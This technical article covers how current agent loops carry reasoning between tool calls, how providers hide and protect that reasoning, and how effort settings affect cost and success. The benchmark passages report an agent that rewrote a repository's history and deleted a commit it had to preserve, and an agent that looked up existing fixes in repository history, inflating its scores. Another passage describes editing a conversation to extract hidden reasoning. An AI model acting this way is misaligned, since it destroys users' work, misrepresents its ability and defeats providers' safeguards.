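6. The program runs the tests and returns the output. If the tests pass, the model writes its answer without calling a tool, which ends the loop.

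Anthropic publishes sample code for such a loop. In outline, it is:

```
conversation = [request]
reply = model(conversation, tools)
while reply stopped to use a tool:
    add the whole reply to conversation, unchanged
    results = run every tool call in reply
    add results to conversation
    reply = model(conversation, tools)
return the text of reply
```

### What remains of the ReAct loop

The cycle of acting and observing is the same as in 2022, but almost everything around it has changed.

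| | ReAct program for HotpotQA, 2022 | Tool-calling loop, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the model knows the format | Six worked examples in every prompt | Training, plus a description of each tool |
| Reasoning | A "Thought" line before every action | Native reasoning, which the model may skip |
| Action | Text after the label "Action", which the program has to interpret | A structured request with a tool name and inputs |
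| Actions per step | One | One or more |
| Result | Text after the label "Observation" | A tool result in a message of its own |
| End of the task | `Finish[answer]`, or seven steps | A reply without a tool call, or a limit set by the developer |

How the program formats the history can affect results even when the information is the same. The original ReAct program joined the history into one block of text. Liu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, with the whole history in one user message, on the multi-turn part of the function-calling test BFCL. Three Qwen models scored about 6% to 8% higher when the history was in the message format they had learned in training. The format of an old-style ReAct prompt may therefore put a current model at a disadvantage, apart from any effect of the written thoughts.

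Some of the original program's techniques no longer work on recent Claude models. The program ended its prompts with "Thought 1:" or "Action 1:" so that the model would continue the text. The nearest equivalent in a chat interface is to write the start of the model's reply, but Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject requests that do this. Yao and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which requires control over the randomness of the output. Temperature is the usual setting for this, and Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a developer changes it. It also rejects requests that force a tool call, so the developer has to let the model decide whether to make one.

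In some frameworks, a "ReAct agent" is only a loop over tool calls. If the model has no native reasoning, or runs with it switched off, the agent may write nothing between actions, which makes it closer to ReAct's action-only baseline than to ReAct.

### How the reasoning gets from one call to the next

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* sets out the choice that a developer faces. Let rₜ be the model's reasoning before action aₜ. If the program keeps the reasoning, the context after the next observation is

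cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

If the program discards it, the context is

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

This last formula is the same as the one for an agent that only acts. The model still reasons before each action, but it can use only its earlier actions and their results. In the login example, the history would show that the model had opened `auth.py` but not why. The model would have to work out the reason again or investigate something else.

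Anthropic's API returns the reasoning in a thinking block, which has a text field and a signature. The text field is empty or holds a summary, while the signature holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the program sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning into the model's prompt. The server ignores anything the developer adds to a text field that was returned empty.

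The program has to return these blocks complete and in their original order until the model gives its final answer. Anthropic sometimes withholds a piece of reasoning for safety reasons and returns it in a block labelled "redacted_thinking" instead of "thinking". A program that keeps only "thinking" blocks will drop it without warning.

OpenAI calls its equivalent a reasoning item. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), o4-mini has to report the weather in Paris. The first response contains a reasoning item and a function call with the city's latitude and longitude. The program runs the function, adds both items and the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. The model then reports a temperature of 16.3°C.

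If OpenAI stores the responses, the program can send the identifier of the last one in the `previous_response_id` field instead of resending the earlier reasoning, which the server then retrieves. Organizations that don't allow OpenAI to store their data receive the reasoning in an encrypted field, which they return much as a Claude user returns a signature.

Anthropic counts everything from a user's message to the final answer as one turn, however many tool calls it includes. In May 2025, OpenAI's models discarded reasoning from earlier turns, and OpenAI said it had trained them to give their best output without it. Since GPT-5.6, the models have kept it by default, so they can also build on their reasoning about the user's previous requests.

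Some interfaces cannot carry reasoning between tool calls. MiniMax (2025), the Chinese company behind the M2 models, complained that OpenAI's older and widely copied Chat Completions interface doesn't let developers send reasoning back to the model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol accept tool calls only through the newer Responses interface, which makes it harder for developers to lose the reasoning by accident.

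Any model could continue a plain-text ReAct trajectory, but encrypted reasoning often can't move between models. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Preserved thinking*, a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, and the API leaves out Fable's reasoning because Opus can't use it. When the conversation returns to Fable, the reasoning is available again if the program kept the reasoning blocks. Moving from Opus 5.5 up to Fable 5.1 preserves the reasoning on Anthropic's own API. OpenAI likewise lets reasoning pass to a more capable model of the same family but not to a less capable one. An agent will therefore often lose its reasoning when it hands routine steps to a cheaper model.

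### Whether keeping the reasoning helps

Several groups have run the same model with and without its earlier reasoning. The table shows scores as percentages.

| Test | Model | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | GPT-5 | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| τ²-bench (successor to τ-bench) | MiniMax-M2 | 64 | 87 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | MiniMax-M2 | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | MiniMax-M2 | 67.9 | 75.7 |
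| xBench (agent tasks) | MiniMax-M2 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | MiniMax-M2 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | DeepTool | 25.8 | 30.0 |

Keeping the reasoning gave better results in all seven comparisons. In its 2025 guide, OpenAI also reported a gain of about 3% on SWE-bench from including reasoning items. Liu and colleagues found gains of about 3% to 5% on multi-turn function calling for two Qwen3 models, averaged over three runs.

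Some of the individual gains are small enough to be chance. OpenAI published the GPT-5 result in its prompting advice in August 2025. The gain is about five of the 115 retail tasks, or four percentage points, which is about the standard error of a single run. OpenAI describes its gains as statistically significant but doesn't give the number of runs. For the AIME result, He and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each of the 30 problems. The gain amounts to little more than one extra problem solved, but they report improvements on all seven of their tests, which is more convincing than any single result.

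The 23-point gain on τ²-bench is much harder to attribute to chance. MiniMax argues that a model without its earlier reasoning loses its plans, hypotheses and intermediate conclusions, and this should matter most in long tasks. The M2 report adds that the benefit is particularly large in deep search and software engineering, but gives no figures. The 2025 figures also show a large gain in search, but their smallest gain is in software. This may be because files and test results record much of what a coding agent has done, so it can reread them to see where it was. In a customer service conversation, the agent's interpretation of the policy may exist only in its reasoning.

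These tests may overstate how much useful information the reasoning contains. MiniMax trained M2 on trajectories that interleave reasoning, actions and observations, and designed it to carry its reasoning forward. Removing the reasoning gives the model a kind of history it rarely saw in training, which could lower its score even if the removed text contained nothing useful. The score of a model trained to work without its earlier reasoning might drop less.

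Keeping all the old reasoning may also do some harm. Sinha and colleagues suggested that deleting it might have helped keep the Qwen3 reasoning models from imitating their own mistakes. A wrong diagnosis that stays in the context could similarly mislead a model. Anthropic says that preserving thinking does not hurt performance, but its documentation gives no measurements.

Long tasks can also run out of space in the context window. MiniMax recommends keeping the reasoning, but in its own tests of M2.7 on web research, it dropped all the model's replies, including the reasoning in them, and all the tool results once they took up more than 30% of the maximum context.

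### What users can see

Anthropic has gradually reduced how much of Claude's reasoning developers can read. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all of it, according to Anthropic's older documentation, whereas the Claude 4 models returned a summary. On newer models, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5, the API returns no readable reasoning by default. Developers can request a summary, but no setting returns the full text. A separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it.

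OpenAI doesn't show its models' raw reasoning either. Developers can request a summary, though for the latest models OpenAI may first require them to verify their organization. The hidden reasoning can make up most of the output. When OpenAI asked o4-mini for a joke, 128 of the 148 tokens the model generated were reasoning.

A summary of a model's reasoning is weaker evidence of why an agent acted than a ReAct thought is, because the summary can omit things the reasoning included.

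Some recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, such as the note about the expired token in the login example. Each update is in its own thinking block, just before the tool call it introduces. A display setting controls what the user sees at that step.

| Display setting | Reasoning | Progress update |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted (the default) | Empty | Empty |
| Updates (in beta) | Empty | Short text |
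| Summarized | Summary | Short text, not marked as an update |

The update in Anthropic's example begins "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token" and then gives the next action. It closely resembles a ReAct thought, but the model writes it for the person watching and reasons in a separate block. The user receives a shortened version of the update, while the model gets the full text back on the next call, so the update could still influence later actions, although that is not its purpose.

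Updates aren't a dependable record of the agent's work, because the model can skip any of them. Anthropic says models write fewer of them at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, which is when a person probably needs them most. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, developers can turn off up-front reasoning and still receive the updates. This setting makes the agent's output look more like a ReAct trajectory than any other setting does.

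OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write similar notes, called tool preambles. In one example, the model tells the user it will check a live weather service. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends labelling these notes as commentary when a program sends them back to the model. Without the label, the model may treat a preamble as its final answer and stop too early.

### Prompts that ask for the reasoning

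On several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the API may refuse a request that tries to get the model's internal reasoning into the visible reply, which is where a ReAct prompt asks for reasoning. The API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the prompts that commonly cause this, including those that ask for a reasoning or scratchpad section before the answer, a running log of the model's reasoning, or a tool input field called "reasoning", "thinking" or "trace". The wording can be anywhere in the request, including a tool's description.

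A literal ReAct prompt seems to fit this description, because it has the model fill in a "Thought:" field before every action. This is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't mention ReAct or that label. Anthropic says only that such requests might be refused. The "think" tool that Anthropic recommended in 2025 also seems to fit, because its input is a written thought.

A refusal can be easy to overlook because the API returns it as a normal response with the stop code "refusal", and the content may be empty. A simple loop that continues only while the model requests a tool would stop there and could return the empty reply as its answer. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output, and recommends changing the prompt instead of retrying on another model.

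Developers can still ask for a short explanation of an answer, the evidence behind it or a summary of the actions taken. The model writes these responses for the user, and they may not match the reasoning that led to the action. The refusals also make it harder to compare prompted thoughts with native reasoning on these models, since the ReAct prompt may be refused.

### Why edited conversations lose their reasoning

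Encryption hides the reasoning from the customer, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can use it. Anthropic says in its help article *Preserved thinking* that a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to print the reasoning inside it.

The concern is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic prohibits unauthorized distillation and says it often happens on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts. The resulting models can acquire capabilities, such as those used in cyberattacks, without the original model's safeguards.

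Anthropic's API now checks that everything before a thinking block is unchanged since the model produced that block, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all earlier messages. The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

Suppose the program in the login example shortens the contents of `auth.py` after step 4 to save space. The reasoning from step 4 fails because it came after the file, while the reasoning from step 2 came before it and still passes. By default, the request can then return an error. The developer can instead have the API drop the affected blocks, so the model continues without them.

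OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2 and also describes it as a safeguard against distillation. Its API drops the reasoning without returning an error, and the cause is listed in a separate response field.

| Change to the conversation | Claude models with the check | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a message at the end | Reasoning stays | Reasoning stays |
| Rewriting an earlier tool result | Error or dropped reasoning | Dropped reasoning |
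| Deleting a whole earlier message | Error or dropped reasoning | Reasoning can stay |
| Moving to a less capable model | Dropped reasoning | Dropped reasoning |
| Moving to an unrelated account | Dropped reasoning on some models | Dropped reasoning |

Anthropic's second reason for the rule about accounts is that reasoning can contain private information that isn't visible in the rest of a transcript. The rule stops someone who obtains a leaked transcript from using Claude to reveal that information.

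Many ordinary programs edit their conversation history, for example to shorten it, insert a reminder or change the available tools. Anthropic offers replacements for these edits, such as a service that summarizes old turns and a way to change tools without touching earlier messages. Developers who keep editing the history lose some of the model's reasoning each time. Anthropic warns that this loss can greatly increase output tokens, and OpenAI warns that answers can get worse as the model repeats earlier work.

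Removing sensitive text has also become more complicated. If a program deletes a password from the history, Anthropic advises developers to have it remove every later thinking block too, because the reasoning might repeat the password and developers have no way to check.

### Correcting the reasoning, and models that leave it open

With Claude or OpenAI's reasoning models, developers can no longer correct an agent by editing its thoughts, as Yao and colleagues did in ALFWorld. They can't find a false statement without the full text, and they can't change the encrypted copy. They can only add a correction as a new message, which leaves the false statement in the context, or discard the whole reasoning block.

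Closed models allow neither small corrections to an agent's reasoning nor replacement of its entire plan, and it is uncertain how much this matters. Mouseli and Moayedi's results suggest that the corrections might have had little effect anyway, but that replacing the plan could have changed what the agent did.

Outside researchers also lose the ability to run experiments that alter a closed model's reasoning. They can only change the prompt and look for differences in the output.

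Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't have these restrictions. In the Qwen3 models that Liu and colleagues tested, the reasoning is plain text between two markers, and the developer decides whether to keep, edit or delete it. MiniMax returns M2's reasoning in a separate, readable field, even when customers use MiniMax's servers. The company argues that this makes failures easier to explain and fix.

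With an open model, the developer's own software has to return the reasoning. Soon after launching M2, MiniMax found that many applications weren't doing this, which noticeably reduced the model's performance. It began working with software makers such as OpenRouter, Ollama and Cline to fix the problem.

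## How effort settings control the amount of planning

In ReAct, the examples in the prompt determined how often the model wrote a thought. With current models, the developer usually picks an effort level, and the model decides at each step whether to reason and for how long.

### From a token budget to adaptive thinking

Developers first controlled how much Claude reasoned before each reply by setting a target number of tokens, `budget_tokens`. Anthropic advised starting near the minimum of 1,024 tokens for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones. Claude could stop well short of the target, but developers still had to guess how much reasoning a task needed. A single target also suits agent loops poorly, because one step may require a diagnosis and the next may only require reading a confirmation.

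In late 2025, Anthropic added a three-level effort setting to Claude Opus 4.5 that worked alongside the thinking budget, `budget_tokens`. Adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether and how much to reason, later replaced the budget. Anthropic has deprecated `budget_tokens` on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and models from version 4.7 onwards reject it.

With adaptive thinking, a model may answer a simple question immediately but reason at length before responding to a difficult bug. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, most of the reasoning in an agent loop usually comes in the first call after a user's message. Later calls that only process tool results may contain none, even at the highest effort. This resembles ReAct's sparse thoughts in ALFWorld.

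### The effort levels

Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, and OpenAI has seven.

| Level | Claude's reasoning at this level | OpenAI's suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| none | Not an effort level for Claude | Tasks where speed is critical and reasoning doesn't help, such as voice or classification |
| minimal | Not an effort level for Claude | Available on some models, with no separate advice |
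| low | As little as possible, and none on simple tasks | Tool use, planning and search with little delay |
| medium | Moderate, sometimes none on simple requests | Most workloads |
| high | On most requests that benefit from it, and deep on complex ones | Hard reasoning, complex debugging and deep planning |
| xhigh | More often and deeper than at high | Deep research and long agent runs |
| max | Most often and deepest, with no constraint on length | The most complex tasks |

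The available levels vary by model. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, for instance, accept max but not xhigh. The default is high on most Claude models but medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so a program that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level will drop from high to medium. The same level can also produce different amounts of reasoning on different models, and Anthropic warns that it does on Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

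Developers can't turn reasoning off on many current models, including Opus 5.5 and every Fable and Mythos model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the effort level "none", while the older GPT-5.5 accepts it.

Anthropic makes some exceptions. Developers can switch reasoning off at any effort level on Sonnet 5, and at high effort or below on Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5. On Opus 4.7 and 4.8, reasoning is off until they turn it on. On Sonnet 5.5, the `between_tools` setting removes up-front reasoning but keeps the progress updates, and it works only at high effort or below.

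### Soft guidance and hard limits

Effort affects the whole response, including the tool calls. At lower levels, Claude tends to combine operations into fewer calls and to act without explaining its plan. At higher levels, it may make more calls and describe its changes in detail. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that Claude reads more files and runs more checks at high effort, while at low effort it is more likely to ask the user for missing context. On two recent models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, the effort level hardly affects the length of replies, so Anthropic suggests asking for shorter ones in the prompt.

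No effort level guarantees a particular number of tokens. The hard limit is `max_tokens`, which caps the total output of one request, including the reasoning. OpenAI calls its version `max_output_tokens` and warns that a model can reach the limit while still reasoning, so the customer pays for the tokens but gets no answer. OpenAI recommends initially leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

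In an agent loop, the limit applies to each call. Twenty calls with a limit of 16,000 tokens each could produce 320,000 tokens, which would cost $6.40 at Opus 5.5's output price. To set a firm limit on the whole task, a developer has to count the tokens or steps in the surrounding program. Anthropic also offers a token budget for the whole loop, but it is only advisory.

### Changing effort during a task

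An agent may need a lot of reasoning to find a bug and very little to rename a file, so it makes sense to vary the effort between steps. But the server writes the effort level into the prompt, and prompt caching works only while the earlier text stays the same, so changing the level can invalidate the cache. In an example from Anthropic, the second request in a conversation read 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third request changed the effort from medium to low, read nothing from the cache and wrote all 3,546 tokens to it again.

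Lowering the effort setting partway through a task can cost more than it saves if the change invalidates the cache. Suppose an agent has a cached history of 200,000 tokens and the change invalidates all of it. At Opus 5.5 prices, writing the history to the cache again costs $1.00, while reading it would have cost $0.04. The difference would pay for 48,000 output tokens, so the change saves money only if it avoids more output than that.

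Per-message effort avoids the problem. The program adds a system message with the new level at the current point in the conversation, so the text before it stays the same and the cache still works. Anthropic introduced this as a beta feature on Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, and later models such as Opus 5.5 support it. Per-message effort can't change the level on Sonnet 5.5 while `between_tools` is on.

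On models without this feature, developers can wait to change the effort setting until something else is about to break the cache. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* gives the example of compaction. Developers can also add a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage more reasoning. Asking the model to answer without deliberating does not reliably reduce reasoning on Haiku 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

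### What more reasoning buys

He and colleagues tested a related control, a limit on the number of reasoning tokens at each step, with their DeepTool models on mathematics and science questions. Accuracy rose as they raised the limit, but by less and less, and it levelled off sooner on easier tests. With a very small limit, a model could do worse than a version trained without reasoning, because its reasoning was shallow or stopped partway through.

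They also calculated the accuracy gained per 1,000 tokens:

efficiency = 1,000 × (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without it) / average tokens per problem

For example, a gain of 20 points from 5,000 tokens gives an efficiency of 4 points per 1,000 tokens, while a gain of 24 points from 8,000 tokens gives 3, so the second setting is more accurate but less efficient. In the tests, efficiency rose at first and then fell, while accuracy often continued to improve. The tests used small models with one tool, and they limited reasoning by cutting it short, whereas an effort level leads a model to reason less.

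*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of effort levels, covering eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on two sets of questions and two agent benchmarks. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at xhigh that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

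This difference is too small to show that xhigh is worse. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, and an agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. Still, the result shows that an extra level of effort can bring no visible gain.

The increase in cost is clearer. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so low effort was already enough. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. The agent made 28.4 model calls per task instead of 14.7, so it reread its growing history more often. Across all the models and tests, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

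Some of the extra work at higher effort was checking. Between the lowest and highest effort levels tested on Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. More checking can still miss serious errors. In a repository cleanup task, the open model GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it had to preserve. Its run at lower effort passed.

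Higher effort also made agents more likely to look for an existing answer. In the original SWE-Bench Pro environment, the repository's history could contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning on this benchmark may therefore come from finding the existing fix.

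Turning reasoning off sometimes raised costs. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 model calls instead of 5.4. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 5 in one of its two conditions, where low effort used 13,274 output tokens per solved task, compared with 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. Higher effort also improved completion for both models tested, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

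A test can show a benefit from more effort only if its tasks are hard enough. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got the same score at all five effort levels on two software projects, although the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest on one of them. The model already earned full marks at its default level, so more effort could not have raised its score.

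### Cost per solved task

Total cost divided by the number of solved tasks is a fairer comparison than the price of a run, because it counts money spent on failures. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, published figures for OpenAI's o1 on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They also ran o1 two or three times at low effort and chose the run that seemed least to substitute reasoning for feedback. The last two rows below assume that the costs cover all 500 problems.

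| | Low effort | High effort | Choice of two low-effort runs | Choice of three low-effort runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $400 | $1,400 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Success rate | 21.0% | 29.1% | 27.3% | 30.3% |
| Problems solved | 105 | about 146 | about 137 | about 152 |
| Cost per solved problem | $3.81 | $9.62 | $5.86 | $7.92 |

High effort solved about 40 more problems for an extra $1,000, or roughly $25 each. That could be a good price if the alternative is an hour of an engineer's time. Choosing among low-effort runs looks cheaper, but the costs exclude the model that judged the runs. The last three success rates are also too close to rank.

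Another option is to start at low effort and switch to high only if the first attempt fails. Sun and colleagues found that this matched or beat the highest effort on success for every model and test, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. The first result is almost guaranteed, since the agent succeeds if either attempt does. The saving depends on how often low effort works. If an attempt costs c_low or c_high, and low effort succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is

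c_low + (1 − p) × c_high

Trying low effort first and retrying failures at high effort is cheaper on average than starting at high effort only if the low-effort success rate, p, is greater than c_low / c_high. For o1, that ratio is 400/1,400, or about 29%, but low effort succeeded only 21% of the time. Starting low would have cost about $1,506, more than using high effort from the start. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the ratio is $0.27/$1.24, or about 22%, which a strong model can more easily exceed. The method also needs a reliable check, such as a good set of tests, to detect when the low-effort attempt has failed.

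### Agents that reason when they should act

Cuadron and colleagues define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. An agent could predict what a test will show, for example, instead of running it. They describe three patterns:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- In rogue actions, it issues a chain of dependent actions without waiting for the first result.
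- In premature disengagement, it stops because its own reasoning predicts the outcome.

"The Danger of Overthinking" tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and collected about 4,000 trajectories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each one from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the agent had solved the problem. Four experts rated 20 of the trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others.

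This correlation does not show that overthinking caused the failures. Smaller models scored higher for overthinking, and a weak model may misread its environment and fail at the task for the same reason. Part of the measure is also outdated, because current interfaces let a model request several tool calls at once.

In the study, o1 overthought more at low effort than at high effort, with average overthinking scores of 2.77 and 2.43, and it solved fewer problems at low effort. These results go against the idea that more reasoning means more overthinking. The interface had a larger effect than the effort level. When o1 at high effort could use native function calling, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05.

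More recent evidence of harm comes from *LOLPlay* (2026), which tests agents on 36 tasks in League of Legends, an online battle game that continues while the model reasons. With every model, low effort had the highest success rate or tied for it. For GPT-6 Astra, going from low to high effort more than doubled the delay and cut the success rate by a third. Medium effort completed slightly more subgoals than low (40.3% against 37.7%), but no more whole tasks. With so few tasks, a fall of a third may mean only a few more failures, and the test did not separate the effect of delay from other effects of effort.

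Prompts can cause unnecessary planning at any effort level. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) told six large open models to develop several approaches to a coding task and implement the best. The instruction multiplied their reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4. In the full comparison, 95.2% of these runs succeeded, compared with 96.5% without the instruction. The models typically worked out about three extra approaches and discarded them.

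Telling a model to do less also has risks. On a task with an ambiguous description, an agent failed three of five runs when the prompt encouraged it to stop early, and none with the ordinary prompt. In the failed runs, the agent had not read a file that contained the missing requirements.

The agent program also affects how much a lower setting saves. Weinberger and Hozez used the same automatic effort control with Claude Sonnet 5 in two programs. It cut costs by about 75% in DeepSeek Harness, which used heavy reasoning by default, but only about 19% in Claude Code. In DeepSeek Harness, all 15 runs succeeded with or without the control, so the tasks were probably too easy to show any loss of quality.

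### The providers' advice on choosing a level

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish recommendations for effort settings, but without supporting measurements. Both companies charge for the tokens that higher effort uses, although neither tells customers to routinely choose the highest level.

| Model | Suggested starting level |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High in general, medium for well-specified agent tasks |
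| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Xhigh for coding and agents |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | Medium for most workloads |

Anthropic says that high effort provides most of the gain in capability for Fable 5.2 and that improvements above it are uneven. This fits the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic recommends max effort mainly for finding out the best a model can do. For Opus 4.7, it warns that max effort can cause overthinking on some tasks, such as those that require structured output. It also warns that Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check when given a long agent prompt.

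OpenAI suggests trying both medium and high for complex agent work, and using xhigh only when a developer's own tests show a benefit that justifies the extra time and cost. Anthropic also tells developers to test several levels on their own tasks, and to repeat the test when they change models. A small test can mislead them. If a developer runs each level once on 89 tasks and the success rate is about 80%, the rates for two levels would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.
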